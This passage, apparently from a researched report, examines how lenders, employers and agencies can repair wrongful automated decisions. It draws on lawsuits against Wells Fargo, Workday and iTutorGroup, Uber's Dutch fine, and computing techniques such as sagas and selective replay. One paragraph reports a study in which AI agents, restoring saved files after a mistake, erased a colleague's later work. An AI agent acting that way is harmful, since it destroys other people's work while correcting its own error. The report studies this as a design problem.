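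The bank had also missed earlier chances to prevent the harm. It had detected the error twice before it introduced a full correction in 2018, according to *Litigation Developments*, a summary by the law firm WBK. Each time, a search for past victims would have found some people who still had their homes. Before the foreclosure sale, the bank can reverse a wrongful refusal by simply offering the modification. The homeowners' right to appeal was little help because they could not see the incorrect figure.

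Wells Fargo apologised and sent homeowners between $5,000 and $15,000. It also offered free, independent mediation (Inman, 2018). Alicia Hernandez, who had lost her home, received $15,000 and sued because she considered this far short of full compensation (Spicer, 2018).

In October 2020 the court approved an $18.5 million settlement for more than 500 homeowners, according to Gibbs Mura's *Wells Fargo Loan Modification Lawsuit*. Payments for economic losses ranged from $14,000 to $116,502, depending on the unpaid loan balance, how long the homeowner had been behind on payments and what the bank had already paid. Homeowners whom lawyers found later received compensation under the same formula. Law360's *Hernandez v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A* (2018), a running record of the case, lists a $40.3 million settlement approved in January 2022, including $8.1 million in legal fees.

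The bank's first offers seem to have been much too low for many people, since even the smallest court-approved payment was close to the largest payment the bank had sent. But the larger sums are still only an estimate of the loss. The bank had refused people a *trial* modification, which becomes permanent only if they keep up the new payments, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2020) noted. Some would have failed the trial and lost the home anyway. A counterfactual test cannot identify them, because the trial never took place.

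None of the payments gave a family back its house. Once a lender has sold a home to a buyer who knew nothing of the error, courts rarely reverse the sale, because that would shift the loss to another innocent household. Nor could the payments undo the years a family spent elsewhere, the changes of school or the strain of the foreclosure.

A separate settlement covered roughly 1,830 customers whom Wells Fargo had wrongly denied loan modifications. They were to receive cheques without filling in a claim form, according to Keller Rohrback, one of the law firms that negotiated the settlement. The bank already knew who they were and had their loan records, so a form would mainly have reduced the number of people paid. Equifax's list is an equally good starting point for automatic payments, but paying all four million people would leave each with too little to make up for a serious loss.

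### One borrower's loss

Ruth's original car loan shows how much of a loss a lender can repair. She borrowed €9,000 over three years at 19% and pays €330 a month. At her bank's rate of 8%, she would have paid €282. After nine payments, she still owes about €7,200. The bank has found its error and offers to refinance that sum at 8% over the remaining 27 months, which would cut her monthly payment by about €37.50.

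| Ruth's car loan | Amount |
|---|---|
| Extra interest over three years at 19% | €1,720 |
| Avoided by refinancing after nine payments | €1,010 |
| Left for the bank to refund | €710 |

The other lender may charge Ruth for early repayment, up to 1% under EU rules, which is €72 here. If the bank pays her about €780 in total, she will be financially close to where she would have been if it had approved her loan at the start, apart from the client she lost. Each month of delay moves part of her loss from the second row of the table to the third. The bank can still repay that part, but only if it finds her and accepts that it owes her a refund as well as a loan.

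The bank could not give Ruth the flat she had chosen, because someone else lives there. Suppose that nine months after the wrongful refusal, a similar flat costs €212,000, which is €12,000 more, and Ruth has wasted €1,500 on a survey and legal fees. The bank could approve her loan now and pay her €13,500 to cover the price rise and the wasted fees.

The size of this loss also depends on chance. If prices had fallen by 6%, Ruth could buy a similar flat for €12,000 less, and in strictly financial terms the wrongful refusal would have saved her money. She would still have lost the flat she wanted and spent nine months in rented housing. Refunds work well for overpriced loans because the loss is the difference between two known interest rates. But when a refused loan was meant to buy something unique, the lender has to estimate what would have happened in a market that has since changed.

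### Changing an AI model and helping past applicants

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company that used AI models in its lending decisions. One model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the attorney general said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. This is closer to an error learned from data than the Equifax and Wells Fargo errors, neither of which arose that way. The attorney general also objected to a fixed rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, and to refusal notices that gave inaccurate reasons.

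Earnest agreed to test its models for unfair results, document how it uses them and report to the attorney general. These steps protect future applicants, but the terms she announced did not include new decisions for people Earnest had already refused. The $2.5 million was a payment to the state, not a refund calculated from anyone's loan.

Changing a model is easier than helping past applicants because the lender doesn't have to identify which people should have been approved. Suppose a test shows that a model refuses 100 more people from one group than a fair model would. The lender could drop the college default rate as an input, or keep it and give it less weight. If 100 of the refused applicants would be approved under each change, but only 60 would be approved under both, then 140 people have a plausible claim to the 100 extra loans. The lender can use either model for future applicants,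 but for past applicants it has to offer loans to all 140 or explain to 40 of them why it chose the model that still refuses them.

A similar difficulty arose in court the following month. In August 2025 a federal judge in California refused to let Black, Hispanic and other applicants sue Wells Fargo as one class over an allegedly discriminatory mortgage lending algorithm, partly because the bank could have had different reasons for turning each of them down. An applicant who wants compensation usually has to show how the model affected her own application, although statistics may be enough to show that the lender should change the model.

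Federal pressure on lenders has also weakened. Many such cases depend on *disparate impact*, the principle that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give these cases low priority, and in November the CFPB proposed removing the principle from its main rule on credit discrimination. State authorities and private lawsuits have therefore become more important. Massachusetts could act against Earnest under its own law, but applicants in a state with weaker laws or a less active attorney general have less protection.

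### Britain's duty to act without a complaint

British rules come closer to requiring a lender to look for the people it has harmed. Since July 2023, a financial firm that finds it has caused customers foreseeable harm must act in good faith and take appropriate steps to remedy the harm, which can include compensation. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders, also expects firms that notice a recurring problem in complaints to consider customers who have not complained.

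The FCA can also impose a scheme on a whole industry. In October 2025 it proposed one for car loans after finding that many lenders had paid dealers commissions without properly telling borrowers. It estimated that about 14 million agreements would qualify for compensation, averaging £700 each. Under the proposal, lenders would contact their customers, including those who had never complained. The same power could apply to a scoring error that had raised the price of loans across the market.

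A scheme of this kind would have suited the overcharged borrowers in the Equifax case, whose lenders held both their addresses and their interest rates. It would suit refused applicants less well. British rules let the firm judge which remedy is appropriate and do not specifically require it to reopen a refusal. A lender could offer a fresh application, a payment for wasted costs or only an apology, and the choice would matter a great deal to someone who had lost a house purchase.

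## Hiring: rejected applicants and jobs already filled

A bank that wrongly refused someone a loan can lend to them a year later without taking a loan away from anyone else. An employer usually has one post to fill, and by the time it discovers a fault in its screening software, somebody else is doing the job. Most rejected applicants also know too little to complain, because they receive a standard email or no reply. Applicants wrongly rejected by faulty software are therefore rarely compensated, and those who are usually get money rather than the job.

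### How one corrected score moves other people

Suppose Ruth is one of ten people who apply to coordinate carers at a home-care company. Software scores the applications, and the company interviews the top three. The software counts only time with the current employer as experience, so it underrates Ruth and another applicant, Dana, who both changed jobs recently. Correcting the fault raises Ruth's score from 68 to 81 and Dana's from 77 to 86.

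| Applicant | Original score | Original place | Place if only Ruth's score changes | Place if both scores change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 88 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Beth | 84 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Carlos | 79 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Dana | 77 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Emil | 74 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Farah | 71 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Ruth | 68 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Goran | 66 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Hana | 61 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Ivo | 55 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

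If the company corrects only Ruth's score, she rises to third and seems to have missed an interview. Carlos, Dana, Emil and Farah each drop a place, though Carlos is the only one of them whose outcome changes. If the company also corrects Dana's score, Ruth comes fourth and would not have had an interview. An employer therefore has to rescore everyone who competed for a post before it can say who lost out, whereas a bank can recheck one application against a fixed threshold.

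Dana lost an interview, which is less than losing the job, because the company would have chosen one of three people. If their chances were equal, she lost a one-in-three chance of being hired, so she would get nothing under a counterfactual test that requires her to show she would probably have got the job. Carlos, who should have come fifth, may have interviewed best and been in the job for months. He did nothing wrong, and dismissing him to make room for Dana would be a second injustice.

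A recruiter may read a ranking from the top until she has enough good candidates, rather than use a fixed cut-off. A low score then harms an applicant only if the recruiter never reached the application, and only a log of which files she opened can show that.

### What a court can order

Employment law does not usually protect people from an employer's plain mistakes. A private company that rejects an applicant because its software miscounts her experience has generally broken no employment law, even if it admits the error. She has a claim if the error puts a protected group at a disadvantage, for instance if the software miscounts the experience of people who change employers and women do so more often after having children.

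In the EU, Dana could also contest a rejection that no human had meaningfully considered. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining automated decision-making* that the GDPR's introductory text gives fully automated recruitment as an example of the decisions the regulation restricts. But if the job has already been filled, a human review won't create a second post.

For discrimination, US law has a well-developed set of remedies:

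| Remedy | What the applicant gets | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Instatement | The job, or the next suitable vacancy | Courts rarely remove the person who holds the post |
| Back pay | Pay lost since the rejection, minus what the applicant earned or could reasonably have earned elsewhere | It normally stops growing once the employer unconditionally offers the job |
| Front pay | Future pay until a post opens, or in place of one | A judge has to estimate how long the loss will last |
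| Retroactive seniority | Length of service counted from when the applicant should have started | It helps only someone the employer now hires |
| Invitation to reapply | Another chance | There may be no job at the end of it |

The Supreme Court set the standard for back pay under Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). Black workers at a North Carolina paper mill had challenged its seniority system and the written tests it used to select people for better jobs. The trial judge refused back pay, partly because the company had not acted in bad faith. The Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that Title VII aims to end discrimination and make its victims whole, so a court should refuse back pay only for reasons that would not defeat those aims if every court applied them. On that reasoning, an employer that bought discriminatory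 software in good faith would still owe back pay, because its good faith does not reduce the applicant's loss.

A year later, in *Franks v. Bowman Transportation Co.*, the court considered Black applicants whom a trucking company had refused long-distance driving jobs because of their race. Hiring them would have repaired only part of the harm, because drivers' benefits and protection from layoffs depended on length of service. The court held that such applicants should ordinarily receive seniority from the date they applied. To deny a particular applicant this seniority, the company had to prove that the person would not have got the job even without discrimination. Australia's employment department took the opposite approach, counting a lack of evidence against people whose benefits it had unlawfully cancelled.

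Other drivers, who had discriminated against nobody, moved down the seniority list. The majority thought it fair for them to share the burden. Chief Justice Burger, who dissented on this point, preferred to make the company pay money so that innocent colleagues would keep their places on the list. Neither approach required anyone to lose a job, and courts have mostly avoided requiring that since.

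German law rules out instatement as a remedy for discrimination, and its equal treatment act instead gives rejected applicants a right to compensation. Applicants who fail the counterfactual test, meaning they would not have got the job even in a fair process, can still receive compensation for non-financial harm, but only up to three months' pay.

### Sharing the pay for lost jobs

The counterfactual test is unworkable when a faulty process has affected hundreds of applicants for dozens of posts. US courts sometimes use a *shortfall* calculation instead, which estimates how many jobs a group lost without deciding who lost them.

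Suppose a company hires 100 people from 1,000 qualified applicants, 300 of whom are over 40. If age made no difference, it would hire about 30 of the 300, but it hires only 10. The shortfall is 20 jobs, and any of the 290 rejected older applicants might have had one. Each of them receives (*E* − *H*) × *L* ÷ *R*, where *E* is the expected number of hires from the group, *H* is the actual number, *L* is the average loss for each job and *R* is the number of qualified applicants rejected from the group.

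Suppose that each lost job cost US$30,000 after deducting earnings elsewhere. The company then owes 20 × $30,000 = $600,000, and each of the 290 receives about $2,070. The alternatives are worse:

| Method | People paid | Payment each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay those who would probably have got a job | 0 | None | None |
| Pay every rejected older applicant the full loss | 290 | $30,000 | $8.7 million |
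| Share out the shortfall | 290 | $2,070 | $600,000 |

Under the first method, the company pays nobody because each of the 290 had only about a 7% chance of being among the missing 20. It would avoid paying for 20 lost jobs because its discrimination was spread across too many people. Sharing the shortfall gets the total right but distributes it badly, because the 20 people who would have been hired get a fraction of their loss and the other 270 are paid for a job they would not have had.

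The method also depends on who counts as qualified. If the company shows that 100 of the older applicants lacked a necessary licence, the expected number of hires drops to about 22 and the total to roughly $370,000. Much of the argument in such cases is therefore about what the job really requires.

It also needs large numbers. If the company picked 100 of the 1,000 at random, the number of older people would average 30, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. A result of 10 is more than four standard deviations too low, and US courts generally take a gap of more than two or three seriously. But if a small employer picked 10 people at random from 100 applicants, 30 of whom were over 40, it would hire three older people on average, and one or none about once in seven times. A small employer could therefore discriminate at the same rate as the company without anyone being able to prove it.

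Rejected applicants can receive both money and jobs. In 2009 a federal court found that the New York fire department's written tests from 1999 and 2002 had unlawfully disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, with an estimated shortfall of 293 jobs. The court later ordered the city to reserve up to 293 places, with retroactive seniority, for people who had taken those tests, if they passed a new test and met the other requirements. In 2014 the city agreed to pay about $98 million to a much larger group. Gordon Food Service, a distributor whose strength test had excluded women from warehouse jobs, agreed with the US Labor Department in 2016 to pay 926 women $1.85 million, about $2,000 each, and to give jobs to 37 of them.

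Neither case involved AI, but both show that an employer can go back to people it rejected years earlier because of a selection test. New York hires firefighters regularly, so it could do this without dismissing anyone. But the first applicants had waited about 15 years for the settlement.

### Ricci: when discarding results wrongs those who did well

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an employer can discriminate by throwing out the results of a test it distrusts and starting again.

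In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, tested 118 firefighters for promotion to lieutenant or captain. White candidates passed much more often than Black or Hispanic ones:

| Test | White: took, passed | Black: took, passed | Hispanic: took, passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 43, 25 | 19, 6 | 15, 3 |
| Captain | 25, 16 | 8, 3 | 8, 3 |

The city had to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers available. With eight lieutenant and seven captain posts open, 19 people were eligible for immediate promotion, 17 of them white and two Hispanic. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it did not. The city's civil service board split two to two, so the results did not take effect and nobody was promoted.

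Eighteen firefighters who had passed, seventeen white and one Hispanic, sued the city. One of them, Frank Ricci, has dyslexia. He had paid someone to record the textbooks, studied many hours a day and come sixth of the 77 candidates for lieutenant.

The court ruled for them five to four. The majority held that the city had discarded the results because of the race of the people who did well, which Title VII normally forbids. An employer can do this only if it has a *strong basis in evidence* that using the results would make it liable for discrimination against the other candidates; fear of a lawsuit is not enough. The gap in pass rates was large enough to start such a case, but not to prove liability. The city also needed strong evidence that the tests were not relevant to the job, or that it had refused an equally good alternative that excluded fewer people.

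Justice Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, thought the city had good reason to doubt the tests. The written part counted for 60% of the mark because of an old union agreement, and nobody had shown that the job required this weighting. Other cities relied more on simulated emergencies and had smaller gaps. She sympathised with the candidates who had done well but pointed out that none of them yet had a right to promotion.

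The city later promoted 14 of the firefighters and in 2011 agreed to pay about $2 million. Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter, had scored highest on the oral part of the lieutenant's test but came 24th overall because the written part counted for more. An appeals court allowed his separate case to go ahead in 2011, so New Haven had to defend itself over the same ranking against both people who had benefited from it and someone who had lost out.

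*Ricci* does not stop an employer from dropping a screening tool for future vacancies. The majority accepted that employers can consider how to make a test fair to every group before anyone takes it. The ruling also does not seem to prevent the home-care company from correcting its experience calculation, because the correction would apply to everyone regardless of race. The case is harder when an employer cancels a ranking because it found that the ranking excluded a protected group. The employer then needs good evidence about the tool, which it may not have if a supplier built it. Offering additional interviews or jobs to those who were left out is often safer than cancelling the results of applicants who succeeded, though preferring people because of their race would also need strong legal grounds.

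### iTutorGroup: an invitation with no job behind it

The clearest order to reconsider applicants rejected by hiring software comes from a case against iTutorGroup, which sold online English lessons to students in China. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, accused the company of programming its application system to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. News reports called the system AI, but the law firm Seyfarth notes that the complaint described only a rule applied to dates of birth.

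An applicant discovered the fault by applying twice. According to the trade publication HR Dive, she was rejected immediately, applied again about a day later with the same details except for a more recent date of birth, and was offered an interview. Such a test works well for detecting a fixed rule, but it would reveal much less about a ranking, where her place also depends on who else has applied.

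iTutorGroup denied the allegations but agreed to pay $365,000 to settle them, as the EEOC (2023) announced. Shared among more than 200 people, that is at most about $1,800 each. Norton Rose Fulbright's *US EEOC's first settlement in AI hiring discrimination* explains that half counted as back pay and half as compensatory damages, and that claimants had to show that the company had rejected them in March or April 2020.

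The company also had to invite the rejected applicants to reapply. Akin Gump's *EEOC Settles Over Recruiting Software in Possible First Ever AI Related Case* adds that the company must report the outcome of each new application to the EEOC and explain in detail any decision not to make an offer. This is close to redoing the hiring decisions under supervision. It suited the company, which had been hiring thousands of US tutors a year and did not need to displace anyone.

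But iTutorGroup had already stopped hiring in the United States, and it had to send the invitations only if it started again. If it never does, the rejected tutors will have received some money but no new decision on their applications. The agreement runs for five years from September 2023, or for three years after hiring resumes if that is later. It was still in force in August 2025, according to Li, who summarised the case for a US archive of civil rights litigation.

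### Workday: tracing applicants across hundreds of employers

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, a supplier of recruitment systems, and says he was rejected every time. He sued the company in 2023, alleging that its AI discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says the employers who use its software make the decisions. No court has found that the software discriminates.

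One feature at issue, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and shows the employer a rating such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the age claim go forward for the group of people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday from 24 September 2020 onwards and whom its AI did not recommend. A "low" rating could count as not being recommended, but she left open whether a "good" rating would.

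Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. The judge thought Workday could probably identify many of the people concerned. The company could see which employers had switched on the AI features and could retrieve applicants' ratings with an employer's consent. Its contracts allowed access to applicants' data under a court order. Where the files didn't give an applicant's age, a graduation year could serve as a proxy.

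The procedure that followed relied much more on the applicants. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025), the judge divided the tracing into three stages:

| Stage | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The applicant | Fills in an online form, listing employers to whom they have applied through Workday since September 2020 |
| 2 | An independent administrator | Compares those names with Workday's list of employers that used its AI features |
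| 3 | Both sides' lawyers | Ask the employers whether the AI recommended each person who has joined |

Mobley's lawyers wanted to let applicants choose from a list of employers. Workday objected that this would be unfair to its customers, HR Dive reports, so applicants had to remember the names themselves, which is hard for someone who has made hundreds of applications over five years. The lawyers also had to publicise the case through social media, at the plaintiffs' expense, and could not use Workday's platform, where the applicants had accounts.

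People had until 7 March 2026 to join the lawsuit, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*, a press release from Winston Cooks, one of the law firms representing them. More than 15,000 joined. That number is tiny compared with the 1.1 billion rejected applications, but the share of eligible people who joined can't be calculated, because one person can account for hundreds of rejections and many employers never switched the features on.

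On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarises the filings, the company argues that for the great majority of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that the applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that had not. This similarity may help Workday's defence, but it also shows that applicants seldom complain about software because they cannot tell from a rejection whether any was involved.

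Mobley's side also wants to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, though Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives only the month. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused in July 2026 to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants, not only employees, can bring age claims based on disparate impact. Federal enforcement has weakened, as it has in lending. In September 2025 the EEOC moved to close its pending disparate impact complaints.

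Even if the applicants win, they will find it easier to stop the software than to get money for past rejections. The judge explained in 2025 that someone seeking an order against future discrimination need only have been denied a chance to compete on equal terms and intend to apply again. Applicants' qualifications do not matter for such an order but could matter a great deal for damages, and the court may need a separate phase to examine people one by one. The shortfall method could reduce that work, but Workday says the data both sides have exchanged so far do not include applicants' ages.

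### Eightfold: a right to see the report first

In January 2026, two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI in a California state court. Eightfold's software rates how well a candidate matches a job, from zero to five. The applicants say the software draws on information they had not supplied, and that employers discard people with low ratings before anyone reads their applications. Eightfold has said it uses data from candidates and its customers and does not scrape social media.

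The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold's ratings are *consumer reports* under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law also used against Equifax, and that California's equivalent law covers them too. They do not have to prove discrimination to win on these claims. An employer that plans to reject someone because of a consumer report must first give them a copy and a summary of their rights. The applicant can then dispute errors. In 2024 the CFPB issued guidance supporting a broad reading of the law for worker scores, but it withdrew the guidance in 2025.

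The suit can bring damages for people already rejected, ranging from $100 to $1,000 each for wilful breaches without proof of loss, but it would not get them the jobs. It would help later applicants more, because they could have errors corrected while the job is still open. If the home-care company had shown Dana her score and the experience it was based on, she could have pointed out the missing years before the interviews. The company would have had to wait a few days for her reply, a much smaller problem than finding the fault after Carlos had started.

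That benefit depends on what the report contains. Dana would have learned nothing from a score of 77 alone. She would also have needed to know that the software counted only her current job, and even then she would not have known how the other nine had scored.

### Uber's removed drivers

Software can also end work that someone already has. In August 2026 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to the regulator's summary, published by the European Data Protection Board as *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while blocked. The regulator also found that Uber had not told them enough about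 the automation.

Uber has appealed. It denies ever automating permanent removals and says suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber also says the case affected few people, since it removed 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The regulator has published no count of its own, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

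The summary states that Uber has stopped the violations. It mentions no order to restore accounts, review old removals or pay drivers. The regulator calculated the fine from Uber's worldwide turnover, so its size does not reflect what drivers lost, and they receive none of it. The decision changes nothing for a driver whom Uber removed in 2019, except that the regulator's finding would support a claim for compensation if it is upheld on appeal. A Swiss digital-rights group, PersonalData.io, is preparing a class action to seek that compensation.

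Reinstatement has become less useful with time. The complaint that led to the fine came from more than 170 drivers and reached the French regulator in 2020, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Six years later, many of those drivers will have sold their cars or found other work.

Yet Uber could reverse these decisions far more easily than an employer could reopen a filled post. It can reactivate an account without removing another driver, though more drivers would share the available trips. It also has records of what each driver earned before being blocked, which are a good starting point for estimating lost income. A human could review the 126 removals from 2021 within days, using the ratings and any explanation the drivers gave. The obstacle is that nobody has ordered Uber to do this and it has no incentive to.

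### What happens when an employer withdraws a tool

There appears to be no documented case of an employer that withdrew an AI screening tool and then voluntarily reconsidered the people it had rejected. iTutorGroup's duty depends on whether it hires again, and the New York and Gordon Food Service cases involved conventional tests and government action. Johnson and colleagues found no such case in their survey of abandoned algorithms. An employer that contacted hundreds of rejected applicants would be unlikely to keep it secret.

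Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting model after engineers found that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The company said its recruiters had never used the model to evaluate candidates. If so, there were no applicants to reconsider. HireVue, which sells software for assessing recorded interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. This changed later assessments, but HireVue's customers had already decided on earlier candidates, and the announcement included no offer to reassess them.

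Employers have understandable reasons not to revisit old rejections. The jobs have been filled, and US employers can often discard hiring records after a year. A letter admitting that software may have wrongly rejected someone could also become evidence in a lawsuit. If a supplier runs the tool, the supplier may know about the fault, but only the employers that use it can reopen a decision.

But going back to applicants need not be expensive. Suppose the home-care company used the faulty software for 50 posts, with ten applicants each. If it kept the applications, it can rescore all 500 by computer and find the people who, like Dana, should have had an interview. It can then write to them, explain the error and guarantee them an interview for the next similar post. Some recruitment software already does this kind of search. Workday's Fetch feature, for example, shows recruiters past applicants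 when a new job opens.

As with Ruth's loan application, the people deciding should not see the old scores. A guaranteed interview is worth less than the one Dana missed if the next post is far away or pays less, and it does not make up for the months in between. But it restores most of what she lost through the fault, which was a chance at a job rather than the job itself. The company can interview four people instead of three so that Dana does not take the place of someone in the new round.

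## Designing decisions so that they can be reversed

The home-care company can offer Dana another interview only if it happens to have kept her application. Many of the repairs in benefits, lending and hiring depended on similar luck, such as finding an old letter in an archive or an address that still worked. An organisation can instead plan for reversal before it makes its first decision.

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem for decades, because computers crash halfway through tasks and leave unfinished work behind. Their methods work reliably inside a machine, but much less reliably once a person has read a letter or gone a month without money.

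### What a machine can take back

Suppose Ruth receives €100 a week in housing benefit. When the benefit comes up for renewal, the agency's software adds her old wage to her new one, as if she still had both jobs, so the agency refuses to renew it. The agency stops paying her, writes to her and informs the city council, which cancels her discount on local tax.

An agency can restore its database to the previous day's state within minutes, but it can't take back a letter it has already sent. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, gives the examples of a printer, which cannot unprint a character, and a cash machine, which cannot recover the notes it has paid out. If a cash machine paid out €50 and crashed before saving a record, it would restart with the €50 still in the customer's account. Engineers call this the *output-commit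 problem*. They solve it by saving everything needed to reconstruct the payment before releasing the notes, which makes the customer wait slightly longer.

The rule ensures that the records match the decision that was sent, even if that decision was wrong. Under it, Ruth's agency saves her payslips, the software version and the refusal before posting the letter. The best time for a final check is just before posting, because that is the last moment when the agency can cancel the refusal without consequences.

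Undoing one step can also mean undoing others. If a program returns to a point before it sent a message, the program that received the message has to go back too, or their records will contradict each other. In the worst case, this *domino effect* takes every program back to the start. Engineers can make all the programs in one system go back together, but the agency cannot reverse the council's decisions. If it withdraws Ruth's refusal, the council still has to make a new decision about her tax discount.

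### Sagas and the second letter

A database normally treats a task as all or nothing and locks the records involved until the task ends, which is impractical when the task takes hours or days. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a task into steps, T1 to Tn, and pairing each step with a *compensating action*, C1, C2 and so on. If the task fails after step j, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order, from Cj back to C1. For example, a traveller who needs five seats ends up with all five or none.

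A compensating action offsets a step without restoring the earlier state. To cancel a seat, the system subtracts one from the current number of bookings. It cannot put back the old number, because other customers have booked since. Similarly, if the agency restored Ruth's whole file to its state in March, it would erase a pay rise she reported in June and start paying her too much.

*Can You Undo It?*, the November 2026 paper on AI agents, tested this problem with text files. When a colleague had edited the file after the agent's mistake, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. A program that merged the versions kept the later work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs. If the edits were on the same line, the program changed nothing and left the conflict for a person to resolve.

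As a saga, Ruth's refusal looks like this:

| Agency's step | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Records the wrong income | Enters the right figure and marks the old one as an error | A trace of the mistake |
| Stops her benefit | Resumes it and pays the arrears | The weeks she went without |
| Sends the refusal | Sends a second letter explaining the error | Anything she did after reading the first |
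| Informs the council | Sends a correction and asks for a new decision | The lost discount, until the council acts |

The second letter is Garcia-Molina and Salem's own example, and they add that firing a missile may be impossible to undo. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a guide for software designers, points out that reversing a bank transfer leaves two entries, the wrong one and its correction. An official file should also keep both, so that Ruth can prove what happened to her.

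Under this design, the programmer has to specify how to undo each step by the time the step is complete. An agency could adopt the same rule and refuse to launch any type of decision without a written reversal procedure. But it should not copy a saga's practice of undoing the latest step first, because Ruth needs her weekly payment back before anyone corrects the council's records.

A saga has compensating actions only for the agency's own steps, not for what other people do. If Ruth falls behind on her rent and her landlord ends the lease, the saga has no action to reverse that.

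### Replaying the past without the fault

Sagas were designed for tasks that fail partway, but Ruth's agency completed its task and found the error months later. Systems that repair old errors by *selective replay* are closer to what the agency needs.

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email server that recorded users' requests, such as to delete a message, as well as the results. An operator who had set up a spam filter wrongly could return the whole server to an earlier point, correct the filter and replay the requests. But a message that someone had already read might then disappear from their inbox, so the server also had to detect and explain such changes.

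Replaying everything is slow and can disturb unaffected work. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, by Kim, Wang and colleagues, describes Retro, a system that repeats only the actions whose inputs have changed. In tests of ten attacks on a computer, Retro repaired the damage from six without help. For two others, a user had to confirm which session belonged to the attacker, and for the remaining two, a user had to redo some work by hand.

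Its successor, Warp, applies a correction to the past. Chandra, Kim and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications*, designed it for websites with a security hole, where nobody may know who exploited it. Ruth's agency could follow the same steps:

1. Correct the income rule and run it on the saved applications.
2. Leave alone every case where the result stays the same.
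3. Where a result changes, find the later decisions that relied on it and run those again too.
4. Pass any case that no longer makes sense to a person.

Ruth could easily end up in the last group. Suppose she moved to a cheaper flat after the refusal. A full replay would pay her benefit for the flat she has left, because the saved application still lists that address. When Warp finds a conflict like this, it queues it for the user to resolve and continues with the rest. The agency would likewise have to ask Ruth when she moved and why.

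When a step can give different answers on different days, Warp also saves the original result and reuses it, so that as far as possible only the correction changes the outcome. An employer that screens applicants with a language model could do the same by keeping the model's summaries and reusing those the fault did not affect. This would not help if the fault was in the summaries themselves.

Warp slowed a test website by about a quarter and used 2 to 3.2 gigabytes of storage a day. How far back a repair can go depends on how long the logs are kept. Kim and colleagues estimated that a two-terabyte disk would let a conference website recover from attacks up to a year old. An agency handling 2,000 applications a week should need far less space for each week of records.

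Replay cannot undo a disclosure, though Warp can help identify the people affected by one. Replay can repeat a user's typing on a corrected web page, because she would probably have typed the same thing, but it cannot reconstruct what people would have done differently. For example, the agency has no record of how Ruth would have lived if her benefit had continued.

### Decisions that wait before taking effect

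Delaying a decision's effects helps because many of them cannot be undone. A *provisional decision* takes full effect only after a set period or a further check. If the agency finds the fault during that time, it can cancel the refusal before Ruth loses anything.

Microsoft calls the point of no return a *pivot transaction* in its guidance on sagas. Designers who identify that point know where to put the delay. For a mortgage lender, it is the foreclosure sale, and for the home-care company, it is the contract with Carlos. For Ruth, it is probably the first rent payment she misses, which could come within days.

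Delaying a decision works best when the decision takes something away. A delay does not help a first-time applicant, who has no money coming in while she waits. Delaying an approval is worse, because it harms someone the agency has found to be entitled. For new applicants, a provisional payment would be more useful than a provisional refusal, but the agency would have to accept that it might not get the money back.

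*Payment during review* extends the delay for people who object. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must have a hearing before the state ends their payments. Similarly, people who ask for a hearing before their Medicaid coverage ends can generally keep it until the decision, but the state may charge them for the care if they lose. The prospect of a debt may discourage people with good cases from objecting. An agency could avoid this by not recovering the money from anyone who objected honestly.

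Both measures depend on the letter Ruth receives. Microsoft's *Pattern 9C*, which gives advice on letting people undo automated actions, lists common failures: people do not realise they can correct the system, do not know how, or cannot tell which output their correction applies to. A provisional refusal should therefore state the income figure used, the date payments will stop and how to object before then.

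### What a four-week hold catches

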